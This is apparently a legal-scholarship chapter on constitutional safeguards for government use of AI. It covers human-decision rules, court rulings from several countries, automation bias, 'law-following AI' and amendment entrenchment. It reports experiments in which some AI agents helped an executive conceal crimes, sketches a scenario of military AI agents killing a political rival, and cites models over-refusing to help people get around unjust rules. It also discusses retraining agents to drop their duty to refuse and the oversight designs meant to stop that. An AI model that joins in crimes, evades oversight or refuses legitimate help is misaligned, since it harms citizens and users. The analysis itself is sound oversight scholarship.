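National governments can reach a similar position more gradually. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. The system is meant to analyse decisions as ministers consider them and to give technical advice. The ministers are still human and still make the decisions. Such advice could improve their work, and ministers everywhere already sign papers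 that others have written. But they could come to accept every recommendation without any change in the cabinet that outsiders could see.

Requiring human officeholders still has some value when they rely on AI advice. A minister who faces punishment for a bad decision has a reason to question the advice behind it, which a machine in the same post would not have. The strength of that reason depends on the rest of the law. If reasonable trust in the system is a defense, she has little to fear from approving everything it recommends. A constitution could remove this defense by making officeholders answerable for the acts of the systems they use as if those acts were their own. This would be somewhat unfair, because she might then be punished for errors that even a careful person could not have found.

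US appointments law suggests another improvement, defining offices by their powers. Rama gave Diella a title with no clear powers, but Miller proposed to let VIC exercise an office's powers without holding the office. A rule that a natural person must exercise any continuing authority to bind citizens would prohibit Miller's plan, at least if he followed it openly. To prove that an official had secretly handed her judgment over to an AI, a court would need to know how she reached her decisions.

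Even this rule would let a government replace most of its staff with AI. In the donor audit, a human commissioner could give the order while AI agents matched the records and sent the demands. *Lucia* extends the law of appointments to lower-level agency officials who run hearings and issue decisions. But the auditors who might have refused the order or leaked it are probably ordinary employees, so the agency could replace all of them and still have a human in every office.

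## Requiring that human beings make the decisions

A human-decision requirement is a rule that a human being must make or effectively review certain state decisions. It can cover an ordinary auditor's work as well as a commissioner's. The protection it gives depends on what the human being has to do.

### Four kinds of human control

Suppose a tax agency's AI system checks returns and drafts demands for unpaid tax. The law could give an official any of four jobs.

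| The official's job | If the official does nothing | Who has to spot a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Decides what the taxpayer owes, perhaps with the system's help | No demand goes out | The official |
| Must approve each demand the system drafts | No demand goes out | The official |
| May intervene while the system sends demands | The demand goes out | The official, and quickly |
| Hears appeals from taxpayers who object | The demand goes out | The taxpayer |

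The second column matters most for the separation of powers. If officials stop work because they believe an order is unlawful, an agency that needs their decisions or signatures cannot send the demands, but one that merely lets them intervene can carry on without them. A clause that calls for "human oversight" could mean any of the four, and a government short of money or patience will probably choose the cheapest.

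### Decisions that software makes alone

France allows agencies to make some decisions without human involvement if a person can reconsider them on appeal. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a law that let agencies base individual decisions entirely on an algorithm. They argued that officials would stop judging each person's situation, and they feared that a self-learning algorithm would change its own rules, so that even the agency would not know which rules it had applied.

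In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets agencies make some decisions by algorithm alone. It reasoned that an agency gives up none of its power when software only applies criteria the agency set in advance. It also relied on the law's safeguards. The agency must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and explain the algorithm's main features on request, and it may not rely on the algorithm alone if secrecy prevents that explanation. When someone appeals, the agency must decide again without relying exclusively on the algorithm. Software also may not decide alone using sensitive data, including data that reveals political opinions, so it could not penalize people by itself using a list of opposition donors.

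The Council partly accepted the senators' point about self-learning systems. An agency must control its software well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the software handled her case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval therefore cannot be the only basis for a decision. An agency could still use machine learning, for example by retraining a system every month and approving each new version. A large language model whose makers leave it unchanged between versions would also satisfy the limit on self-revision. The agency would have more trouble meeting the duty to explain, since nobody can yet fully explain how such a model reaches an answer.

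Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an agency to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor room for judgement. A fee set by a fixed table could qualify, while a decision to expel a student for misconduct could not. But section 35a is only an ordinary statute, and it does not apply if an official takes part in the decision, however briefly.

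The Basic Law has an older rule that might reach further. Article 33(4) reserves the regular exercise of sovereign powers, as a rule, for members of the public service who owe the state service and loyalty under public law. Its drafters were thinking of career officials, not software, and "as a rule" allows exceptions. In 2012, for example, the Federal Constitutional Court let the state of Hesse entrust a secure psychiatric hospital to a private company. No court seems to have used Article 33(4) against an AI system. The rule is attractive to someone drafting a constitution because it reserves state power for people with a particular legal position. German career officials normally hold their posts for life, and they must raise any doubts about the legality of an order with their superiors.

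Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, heard a case about an algorithm that the education ministry used in 2016 to assign newly recruited teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers were sent far from home although posts were free in the provinces they had asked for. The ministry argued that the algorithm merely translated its instructions into mathematics. A lower court ruled for the teachers, partly because it thought computers should only assist officials.

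The Council of State (Consiglio di Stato) agreed with the result but was much more favorable to automation. In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), it wrote that agencies should generally welcome software for repetitive work because it is faster and rules out an official's negligence or malice. It saw no reason in principle to keep software out of discretionary decisions, which is the opposite of the German rule. But it required that people be able to find out how the algorithm works, even if its manufacturer claims trade secrets, and that the decision remain attributable to the authority that holds the power. It also drew from European law the principle that a decision must involve a person who can check, confirm or refute the automated result.

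The ministry lost because it could not show how the algorithm had assigned the posts, so the judges never had to decide how closely a person must look at each case. They also praised procedures in which software leads directly to the final decision. Such a procedure seems to leave no place for a human contribution, unless checking the system as a whole is enough. The judges saw a benefit in software excluding malicious officials, but it also excludes honest officials who would have refused an improper order.

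### Software that only advises

Governments can avoid rules on automated decisions by adding a person at the end of the process. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that the regulation gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of human review. A commentary from the University of Antwerp explains why the word "solely" makes the article almost useless against tax authorities. After an algorithm picks out a taxpayer, several officials may draft an audit plan, rank the cases and estimate costs, and any of these steps can make the decision no longer solely automated. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, many victims reported being told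 by officials that they were targets because an algorithm had selected them, yet nobody invoked Article 22.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The Slovak Constitutional Court had gone further two years earlier, under Slovakia's constitution.

The Slovak case concerned eKasa, a system that sends every shop receipt in the country to the tax authority as the shop issues it. The authority combined the receipts with other data and used machine learning to score businesses by their risk of tax fraud. Officials then used the scores to decide which businesses to inspect. The law required shops to send the receipts but did not mention scoring, which the authority had introduced by a management decision. Thirty-three members of parliament challenged the arrangement.

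The Slovak Constitutional Court ruled for the challengers in *Nález PL. ÚS 25/2019-117* (2021). Husovec's *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making* sets out the reasoning in translation. The court held that assessing a person automatically from her data restricts her rights even if nothing happens to her afterwards, so parliament must authorise it by statute. This applies even when an official makes the final decision. The judges observed that an official will often not correct the system's result critically enough, or at all.

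Parliament must also provide three safeguards. People must be able to learn that a system is assessing them and to challenge its errors, and someone independent must supervise the system both before and while it is in use. The judges thought individual complaints were not enough, because one person should not have to keep correcting an administration's systematic faults. As a last resort, an authority or court must be able to order officials to stop using the system.

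Of the four rulings, the Slovak one would restrict the donor audit most, because a Slovak agency would need a statute before it could use software even to rank taxpayers for inspection. But the ruling may not have changed much in practice. Jancat's *Automation of processes* describes the legislature as passive about automated decision-making in administrative proceedings and lists the tax authority's risk-scoring system among the tools already in use.

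### A judge who consulted ChatGPT

Colombia's Constitutional Court had to consider whether a judge or ChatGPT had really decided a case. A mother living in extreme poverty sued her autistic son's health insurer, which had refused to exempt him from fees for his therapy or to pay for his transport. A municipal court ruled mostly in her favour, and a second judge confirmed that ruling on 30 January 2023. He then announced that he would use ChatGPT to extend his arguments, and copied four questions and its answers into the judgment. One question was whether courts should grant claims like this one.

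Colombia's Constitutional Court let stand a ruling by a judge who had used ChatGPT. According to the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), he had stated his thesis, identified the law and a similar precedent, and resolved the case before he consulted the chatbot. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *ABC Sentencia IA T-323-24* (2024), the official guide that the judiciary sent to every court, states that a judicial decision is invalid if an AI system takes it without a judge's own assessment. A human judge must interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, give reasons and reach the result.

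The court still criticised him for reproducing ChatGPT's answer, which attributed the exemption for autistic children to a statute that does not contain it. Judges may ask a general chatbot for descriptive information, such as what autism is, but may not ask it how to resolve a case. They must tell the parties that they used AI, explain why and how, and verify what it produced. The court worried that this checking could leave judges with more work than before.

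The test of whether the judge decided before consulting the chatbot is sensible but hard to apply. The court's evidence was the order of the paragraphs in his judgment and his testimony under oath. Another judge could get the answer from a chatbot, then write the reasons first and mention the chatbot last or not at all. This judge came under review because he disclosed his use of the chatbot, which gives less scrupulous judges a reason to conceal theirs.

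### Maggy Krell's proposed amendment

California may soon vote on a similar rule for legislators. According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), Maggy Krell, a Democratic state Assembly member, said that "AI is not the 4th branch of government" and planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking.

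The amendment would go into Article IV of California's constitution, which governs the legislature. Members could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, and Krell does not propose a complete ban on using it to draft them. But a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgement in making it. The amendment needs a two-thirds vote in each house and then voters' approval. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill partly because she wants voters to discuss what role AI should have.

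NPR reports that Krell did not explain how anyone would determine that AI had replaced human decision-making. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, raised the difficulty of telling assistance from replacement and said that such a rule must be precise about what it forbids and to whom. Suppose a member asks a model for a bill on rents, changes two sentences and persuades 60 colleagues to vote for it. The model wrote nearly all the text, but 61 elected people chose to make it law. Lobbyists already write bills that members adopt with few changes, and few people would say that the lobbyists have replaced the legislature.

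If a vote is always enough to show human judgement, the amendment will never invalidate anything. If it is not, courts will have to investigate how legislators made up their minds, and any company that dislikes a statute will have a reason to demand legislators' chat records. That would give the courts considerable power over the legislature. The amendment would not restrain an AI-enabled executive, because Article IV does not govern the governor or the state's agencies. It could even make the imbalance between the branches slightly worse by making legislators nervous about tools that the executive uses freely.

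Krell's concern is still reasonable. Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania told NPR that legislators who rely on AI too much might stop thinking problems through, though he also said AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking. A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. It could, for example, require members to disclose any AI-drafted text before a vote and set a minimum period between publication and the vote so that people have time to read it.

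### Should people have a right to a human decision?

Governments have been quick to endorse such a right. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay as having endorsed it in some form, usually as a right to have a person with final authority review an important decision. Legal scholars have been more sceptical. Shany (2023) tests the right against the grounds on which earlier human rights won recognition: moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Political support seems the easiest of these to show, given the governments listed above.

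The American law professor Aziz Huq is the best-known critic of this requirement. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) observes that no jurisdiction has precisely defined the right. He considers the possible justifications for it and finds none of them adequate, according to the summary in The Regulatory Review, *A Right to a Better Decision*. He thinks people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

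His conclusion is easiest to accept where accuracy is the aim. If a machine wrongly refuses 2 percent of disability claims and officials wrongly refuse 6 percent, a right to have an official decide would hurt the people it is meant to protect. Human officials can also be biased or tired, and the reasons they give are not always their real ones. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, proposes the opposite right, to demand automation where it outperforms people. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, thinks responsible use of machine learning might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than agencies do now. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law needs other ways to foster human agency.

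The reply based on dignity is that when a decision judges a person, she is owed the attention of someone who understands what the judgement means to her. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations, which critics of human error overlook. This argument is persuasive for parole hearings and child custody disputes, but much less so for parking fines. An official who signs a printout without reading it also fails to show the person respect.

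Others defend human involvement because it gives people someone to argue with. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside general regulation of the systems. In practice this right resembles the French appeal. It helps people who know about the decision and can wait for the result.

Huq's argument is strong against a right that belongs to each individual, but it does not address the main reason for wanting human officials here. The Treasury and IRS heads who refused Nixon's audits were useful because they could say no, even if they were no better than a computer at calculating tax. An AI system could assess every opposition donor with perfect accuracy and still be carrying out an abuse. That is a reason for a structural rule that binds the government whether or not anyone complains. People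 can also waive a right, and an agency could get most of them to do so by offering a choice between a machine's decision today and a person's in eight months.

### Do human reviewers correct machines?

Requiring a human to make the decision is a check on an AI system only if that human sometimes disagrees with it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people for oversight that the evidence suggested people could not provide. Green added that such policies can make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty systems. He wanted agencies to show first that an algorithm was suitable and that the proposed oversight worked, and then to submit both to democratic review.

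Experiments since then have mostly supported his pessimism. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Those advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow it as those advised by one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the system.

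Qazi and colleagues tested expert reviewers in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They asked 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI to diagnose six cases. Half the doctors could consult correct advice from a language model, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 percent on average and the second about 73 percent. The sample was small, but the doctors knew that such models make mistakes.

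Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people who solved reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant's answers were right. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than among people without an assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Wrong answers from the assistant still lowered accuracy in the later experiments, whether participants worked under time pressure or received payment and feedback for each correct answer.

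These experiments measure whether people notice errors. None of them tested whether officials would carry out an order they might find improper, so they provide little evidence about refusal. An auditor who misses a miscalculated deduction may still notice that everyone on her list gave money to the same party, but only if she sees enough of the list and has enough time to think about it.

### Five minutes per decision

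Suppose an agency makes one million decisions a year, and one of its 50 reviewers must approve each one. If each reviewer works 1,700 hours a year, together they have 85,000 hours, or 5.1 minutes per decision.

According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), Nevada wanted AI to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. The system would read the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a result. A human referee would sign the decision if they agreed, but would have to revise it if they disagreed, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. The investigation may be a sensible way to find faults in the system, but it makes disagreeing much more trouble than agreeing.

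If the agency's work then grows to ten million decisions with the same staff, each decision gets 31 seconds. The protection has weakened without a vote to change the law, even though a human being still approves every decision. To keep even five minutes per decision, the agency would need 500 reviewers. To spend the three hours that a Nevada ruling used to take, it would need about 1,765 reviewers for the original million cases and about 17,650 for ten million.

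A drafter therefore needs a rule that increases the number of reviewers as the number of decisions grows, such as a limit on how many decisions one person may approve in a day. With a limit of 20, a reviewer working an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each decision and can complete about 4,250 a year, so a million decisions a year would require about 235 reviewers. The constitution could require the legislature to set such a limit without specifying the number, since tax assessments and deportations need very different amounts of time.

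Human approval requires much less labour if it covers only decisions that impose a burden or refuse a benefit. If one decision in ten is of this kind, the original 50 reviewers have 51 minutes for each one they review. Claimants with straightforward cases can get their money the same day. But a government could abuse the automatic approvals instead, by granting licences to its friends.

Random checks would guard against some of this. At three hours per case, the 50 reviewers could examine about 28,300 cases a year, enough to estimate the general error rate quite precisely whether the agency makes one million decisions or ten million. Random checks are much worse at finding a small, targeted abuse. If the agency singles out 200 opposition donors, the sample would include about six of them out of one million decisions, and probably one or none out of ten million. Each file might look normal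 by itself, so the reviewers would need the power to search all the decisions and compare how the agency treats different groups.

Giving a reviewer time to examine a case helps only if she can refuse to approve the decision. Her refusal should stop the decision, and a manager who gives the file to someone else should have to leave her written objection in it, where a court can read it. The agency should scrutinize approvals as closely as refusals. It could mix cases with known errors into the reviewers' work, as airport security services insert images of weapons into baggage scans. It could then publish how many the reviewers caught, so that a reviewer who approved everything would have to explain the errors she missed.

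A human reviewer also needs to keep her job after refusing approval. If the president can dismiss her at will, she has good reason to approve, and the government can replace her with someone more obedient. Protection by statute may be enough in many countries. In the United States it is less secure after *Slaughter*, especially for a reviewer whose final say over other people's rights might make her an officer under the test in *Lucia*. An American amendment that requires human approval should therefore state the permitted grounds for dismissing reviewers and let a dismissed reviewer challenge her dismissal in court before the agency replaces her.

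## Requiring government AI to follow the law and answer to more than one branch

A human reviewer can stop an unlawful order only if she sees it. Some lawyers would therefore build a duty to refuse unlawful orders into the software that carries them out, a check that used to depend on officials' consciences. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that the law should require this of AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government.

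### Loyal agents and henchmen

An agent is loyal if it consistently follows its user's instructions and acts for its user's benefit. A law-following AI is loyal only within the law. It refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. An "AI henchman", as O'Keefe and colleagues call it, treats the law only as a risk to its user. It will often behave lawfully, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it will break the law when that serves its user better.

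A president may risk little by breaking the law. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists reasons why the threat of later punishment does little to restrain governments: officials have immunity from many lawsuits, the state often pays their damages, and a president may pardon them. An AI agent that merely obeys its user lacks even a human official's fear of prison and disgrace, so law-following AI is meant to prevent the illegal act itself. Few of the more than forty scholars at the workshop disputed that liability would deter government AI less than it deters government employees.

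O'Keefe and colleagues prefer training agents to follow the law rather than ethical principles, because elected legislatures make laws, the sources of law are well known, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. A company's own values have much less legitimacy. In early 2024 Google's image generator portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, which convinced many people that such products reflected the politics of the companies' staff.

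Older proposals for law-abiding machines had programmers translate a few rules into code. A law-following AI would instead read statutes and judgments as a lawyer does. O'Keefe and colleagues care most that it obeys constitutional law, criminal law and basic tort law. They do not require perfect obedience to every law, and they accept that an agent may sometimes have to take a legal risk.

### Duties without personhood

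Existing law places duties on the people who build or use software. O'Keefe and colleagues would also place duties on AI agents, which they would treat as "legal actors". A legal actor has duties and can take actions of its own under the law, but it need not have any rights. A legal person, such as a company, has both rights and duties. The two need not go together, since small children already have rights but hardly any duties. The troubling precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge and reject as a model. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical review of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a more ordinary parallel in Spain's entities without legal personality.

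The main argument for the change is that an agent able to understand and follow a legal duty should have to follow it. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

Unless government AI has a legal duty to follow the law, replacing an official with software can leave a victim with nobody to sue. Suppose a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and the prisoner goes blind. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, the civil rights statute would not apply to it, because it is not a "person". The medical staff would not be liable, because the agent had deceived them, and in some states the government is immune.

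A duty on the agent would not compensate the prisoner either, since software has no money. The state would have to let him sue the state itself, much as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest Congress could let people sue the federal government when its lawless agents harm them. The duty's main use is to set a standard that an agent must meet before a government deploys it.

Many legal duties depend on intent, and people disagree about whether software can intend anything. Courts already infer people's intentions from their conduct, and they could examine an agent's instructions and written reasoning in the same way. In the donor audit, an instruction to select opposition donors would leave little doubt about the purpose.

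### Where the donor audit would stop

A law-following agent would refuse the donor audit only if the audit were illegal. If the agency is the IRS, the audit probably is illegal. Section 7217 of the US tax code makes it a crime for a president to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, and choosing targets because of their political donations probably violates the First Amendment too. The agent should then refuse the order before matching any names.

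The other four designs give another branch some control over the system. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the first three as open questions in their 2026 research agenda.

| Design | Where the donor audit would stop | How the design could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | When the agents receive the order | The agents never learn how officials chose the names |
| Legislative authorisation | Before the order, if no law lets the system choose audit targets | The authorisation is too broad |
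| Automatic compliance with court orders | When a judge orders a halt | The demands have already gone out |
| Reports to legislative committees | Nowhere, unless someone acts on the report | The committee's majority supports the president |
| Shared authority over instructions and updates | When the White House tries to remove the agents' duty to refuse | The second body agrees to the change |

Officials could get around a law-following agent by dividing the work. One person could compile the donor list and give the agents only names and tax numbers. Engineers may also have good reasons to keep agents apart. DiNapoli suggests that agents advising a president should have separate stores of data, so that facts one of them invents do not reach the others. A rule for government agents should therefore require every bulk order to state how officials selected its targets, and require the agents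 to stop if that information is missing.

Legislative authorisation works best when it covers a specific function. A statute might let a system check the arithmetic on tax returns but not choose whom to audit. It could also require a test of whether the system follows the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before an agent receives government power, there should be proof that it will obey the law even when told not to. *Law-Following AI* suggests making a minimum score on such a test a condition of deployment, and the donor audit would make a good test question. Rozenshtein points out that a president could veto the statute, interpret it narrowly or use secrecy to shield a system from it. A constitutional amendment does not need the president's signature, but Rozenshtein considers one unrealistic in the United States.

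In an ordinary injunction, a judge orders officials to stop, and an AI henchman would obey the order only as far as its user's interests required. If the system complied with court orders automatically, the judge could halt the AI agents directly. But the donor audit takes only a day, so the court would also need time to act. The constitution could provide that time by requiring the agency to notify people selected in bulk and then hold its demands for two weeks. The system would also have to verify each court order, because otherwise anyone who could forge one could shut down tax collection.

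Reports to a committee should go to both its majority and opposition members. They should describe how the system chose its targets but leave out the tax returns, because legislators could themselves leak the donors' finances. The 2026 agenda asks whether another AI system could audit the executive's systems without revealing sensitive information, which would reduce the risk of leaks.

Shared authority protects the other safeguards. An agent's standing instructions and the version of the model it runs largely determine what it will refuse, so under this design neither could change without the approval of a second body, such as a panel appointed by the courts. *Law-Following AI* describes chips that could enforce this rule by running only certified agents, much as an iPhone runs only apps that Apple allows. Urgent security repairs could take effect immediately and lapse after three days unless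 the panel approved them.

### Existing models and rules

Whether a model refuses a criminal order seems to depend heavily on who built it. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes experiments in which a chief executive told AI agents to help hide crimes for the company's profit. The researchers ran the scenario ten times with each model, and the agent obeyed in most runs. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, and Nova 2 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was committing a crime. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 refused every time, as did Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

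The refusals suggest that developers can build agents that refuse to commit at least flagrant crimes. The other results suggest that a government wanting obedience could buy a different model. In the experiments, the order came from a company. The donor audit would be a harder test because the order would come from a lawful authority, might come with a legal opinion, and would consist of steps that look like routine tax work.

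Some developers already tell their models to obey the law. OpenAI's published rules of February 2025, for example, required its models to comply with applicable laws, but a company can rewrite its own rules. Lawmakers have proposed related duties for developers. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies companies should assess. Bills introduced in New York and Illinois in early 2025 defined serious harm to include conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it. None of these measures was designed to make a government's own AI agents refuse an official's order. In May 2026 the research agenda still treated congressional approval of individual systems as a question to investigate.

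### Disputes about what the law means

Executive lawyers could interpret the law to allow the donor audit. Section 7217 forbids requests to audit a "particular taxpayer", and they might argue that an order covering every opposition donor does not name a particular taxpayer. If the agents had to accept that opinion, they would carry out the audit while working as designed. The 2026 agenda raises the question of whether the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, needs reform to keep it from issuing biased opinions that approve harmful uses of AI.

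An agent could instead rely on its own reading of the law. Legal ability is no longer the main obstacle, since Lawfare reports that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in spring 2025, and much stronger models have followed. But even able lawyers disagree about how to interpret a statute. An agent that looked only at the words of section 7217 might accept the executive's argument, while one that considered the section's purpose would probably reject it, so a developer who chooses between these methods is making a constitutional decision for the whole government.

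O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. This makes the courts the authority, and it would probably stop the donor audit, but it works badly for the many rules that bind the executive and rarely reach a court. Advisory opinions are a partial solution in some countries. Canada's government, for instance, can ask its Supreme Court for one without waiting for a lawsuit, and a constitution could let a legislative minority do the same when an agent reports that the law is unclear. US federal courts do not give advisory opinions.

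### Removing the duty by retraining

Anyone who can retrain an agent can train it to stop refusing illegal orders. The White House could also switch to a model that never had a duty to refuse them. Even an honest government cannot be certain that its agents will follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods do not strongly guarantee how an advanced agent will behave.

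Certified chips and shared control of updates would make tampering harder. The law could also make tampering less useful by denying legal effect to an uncertified agent's actions, much as courts set aside unlawful regulations. Each audit demand would carry a digital signature identifying the system that issued it, and a donor could ignore any demand without a valid signature.

This remedy works for tax demands because they need legal force, but it does nothing about secret or physical harm. In one of O'Keefe and colleagues' scenarios, a president orders the military's AI hacking agents to kill a rival candidate, and they steer the rival's self-driving campaign bus off a bridge. A court can't reverse a death, so agents that control weapons or break into computers need the strongest protection against retraining.

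### Whether Congress can bind the president's tools

After *Slaughter*, a president could argue that if an AI agent can refuse his orders, some executive power is beyond his control. The best reply is that the Constitution tells him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", so he has no authority to order a crime and loses no power when an agent refuses to commit one. That reply is weaker when the law is unclear, because the agent is then following someone else's interpretation instead of the president's. Rozenshtein suggests that courts could read the Constitution as allowing Congress to regulate the executive's AI, but he said so before *Slaughter*.

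A statute requiring AI agents to refuse plainly illegal orders has a reasonable chance of surviving in court, especially if the requirement is a condition of the funding used to buy them. A statute letting a congressional committee veto updates is very unlikely to survive, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress may not give one of its houses a veto over executive decisions. In the United States, giving a committee that power would need a constitutional amendment.

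The Oval Office model that DiNapoli expects would be the hardest system to regulate. A president might come to rely on it heavily. DiNapoli cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 44 percent of senior executives said they would override a planned decision because of AI, and another 38 percent said they would trust AI to decide for them.

Such a model would produce an unusually full record of how a president reached a decision. DiNapoli thinks the duty to keep presidential records may cover the president's questions and some of the training data as well as the model's answers. In the donor audit, the questions could show whether the president had asked for a list of opponents to investigate. The president might claim executive privilege, which protects confidential advice to a president, and a court would have to decide whether the privilege covers a conversation with software.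 In any case, the records would help investigators afterwards but would not stop the audit.

DiNapoli also asks whether a president who defers to a model has given up duties that belong to him alone. The Office of Legal Counsel has concluded, for instance, that only the president may decide whether to approve a bill. If he signs whatever the model recommends, he has formally decided, though perhaps without exercising any judgement. DiNapoli leaves open whether the Constitution forbids that. A court would find it very hard to enforce such a ban, since presidents have always been free to follow advisers without question.

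### An unelected check

Refusals by unelected AI agents could obstruct an elected government. A human auditor who wrongly believes an audit is illegal delays a few files, but a widely used model that makes the same mistake could halt an entire agency. Participants in the 2025 workshop also worried about discrimination. A model might learn that men commit more violent crime than women and refuse a man's request that it would have granted to a woman.

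But elected legislators write most of the law the agent applies, and they can change it if they dislike the results. An agent's refusal also need not be final. The agent could give written reasons that the government can challenge in court, and officials could remain free to do the work themselves and answer for it. A president who wanted the donor audit would then need human auditors again, and some of them might refuse. This arrangement works only if the agency still employs enough human auditors.

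Human officials sometimes also refuse orders that are legal but wrong. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked language models to help people get around rules that were unjust or absurd, that came from an illegitimate authority, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4 percent of 14,650 such requests, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. Training models to respect rules may therefore make them respect bad ones too.

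A legislature loyal to the president could repeal section 7217 and authorise audits of political donors. A law-following agent would still have First Amendment grounds to refuse. But if the same majority could amend the constitution as easily as a statute, it could remove those grounds too, and the agent would have no legal reason to refuse.

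## How hard an AI provision should be to amend

Entrenchment could keep a president's majority from quickly repealing the laws that a law-following agent obeys. A simple majority can repeal the least entrenched rules in an afternoon, while no amendment may remove the most entrenched ones. Most constitutional rules lie between these extremes. Choosing the right degree of entrenchment is unusually difficult for AI, because a rule may need correcting within a few years and the government most likely to propose the correction is the one that the rule restrains.

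### Ways to slow an amendment

| Device | Example | What a governing party needs | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | Two-thirds of Hungary's parliament | More seats | A party can win the seats with far fewer of the votes |
| Repeated votes | Two votes in Greece, at least a month apart | A majority that holds together | A disciplined party loses only time |
| Intervening election | A newly elected Greek parliament must settle the text | Enough seats or allies afterwards | Voters may care more about other issues |
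| Referendum | California's voters must approve amendments | Popular support | The government can flood the campaign with its own messages |
| Consent of the regions | Three-quarters of the American states | Support across the country | Thirteen states can block a useful update |

A high amendment threshold protects less than it appears to if the electoral system can give a party a much larger share of seats than of votes. *Tiered Constitutional Design* (Dixon and Landau, 2018) describes how this happened in Hungary in 2010, when the Fidesz party won a simple majority of the votes but more than two-thirds of the seats. Because parliament alone could amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote, Fidesz was able to reduce the Constitutional Court's jurisdiction and then replace the whole constitution with one that made the party harder to remove.

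Delaying amendments matters more when the executive can act quickly. A president whose party could amend the constitution in a week could lift a ban on political audits, have AI agents audit every opposition donor in a day, and restore the ban before the election. Requiring an election before an amendment takes effect would prevent this, because the voters the president wanted to influence would already have voted. A higher vote threshold would not stop a party with enough seats to meet it.

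### Updating a rule without letting the executive remove it

Suppose that in December 2025 a drafter had required a judge's approval for government AI agents but exempted any task they could finish within a day. Agents then worked for only minutes at a time, so the exemption would have looked harmless. A year later it would have covered the donor audit. A legislature that could amend the clause by a bare majority could close the gap at once, but it could also widen the exemption.

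According to Dixon and Landau, flexible amendment rules let elected politicians update the text and overrule judges who have misread it. Rigid rules keep the basic rules of politics stable and make it harder for a party to use amendments to keep itself in power permanently. They argue that a medium threshold for every provision is a poor compromise because it may be too high for routine corrections and still too low to stop abuse.

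They recommend a tiered design, in which most of the constitution is fairly easy to amend and a few provisions are much harder. South Africa has a more demanding procedure for amending certain basic principles, and Ecuador has one for changing the "fundamental structure" of the state. In a later essay on the legal blog Balkinization (2022), Dixon adds that amendment rules should also be sensitive to time. Older constitutions have crude versions of this, such as the US ban, until 1808, on amending certain provisions about slavery.

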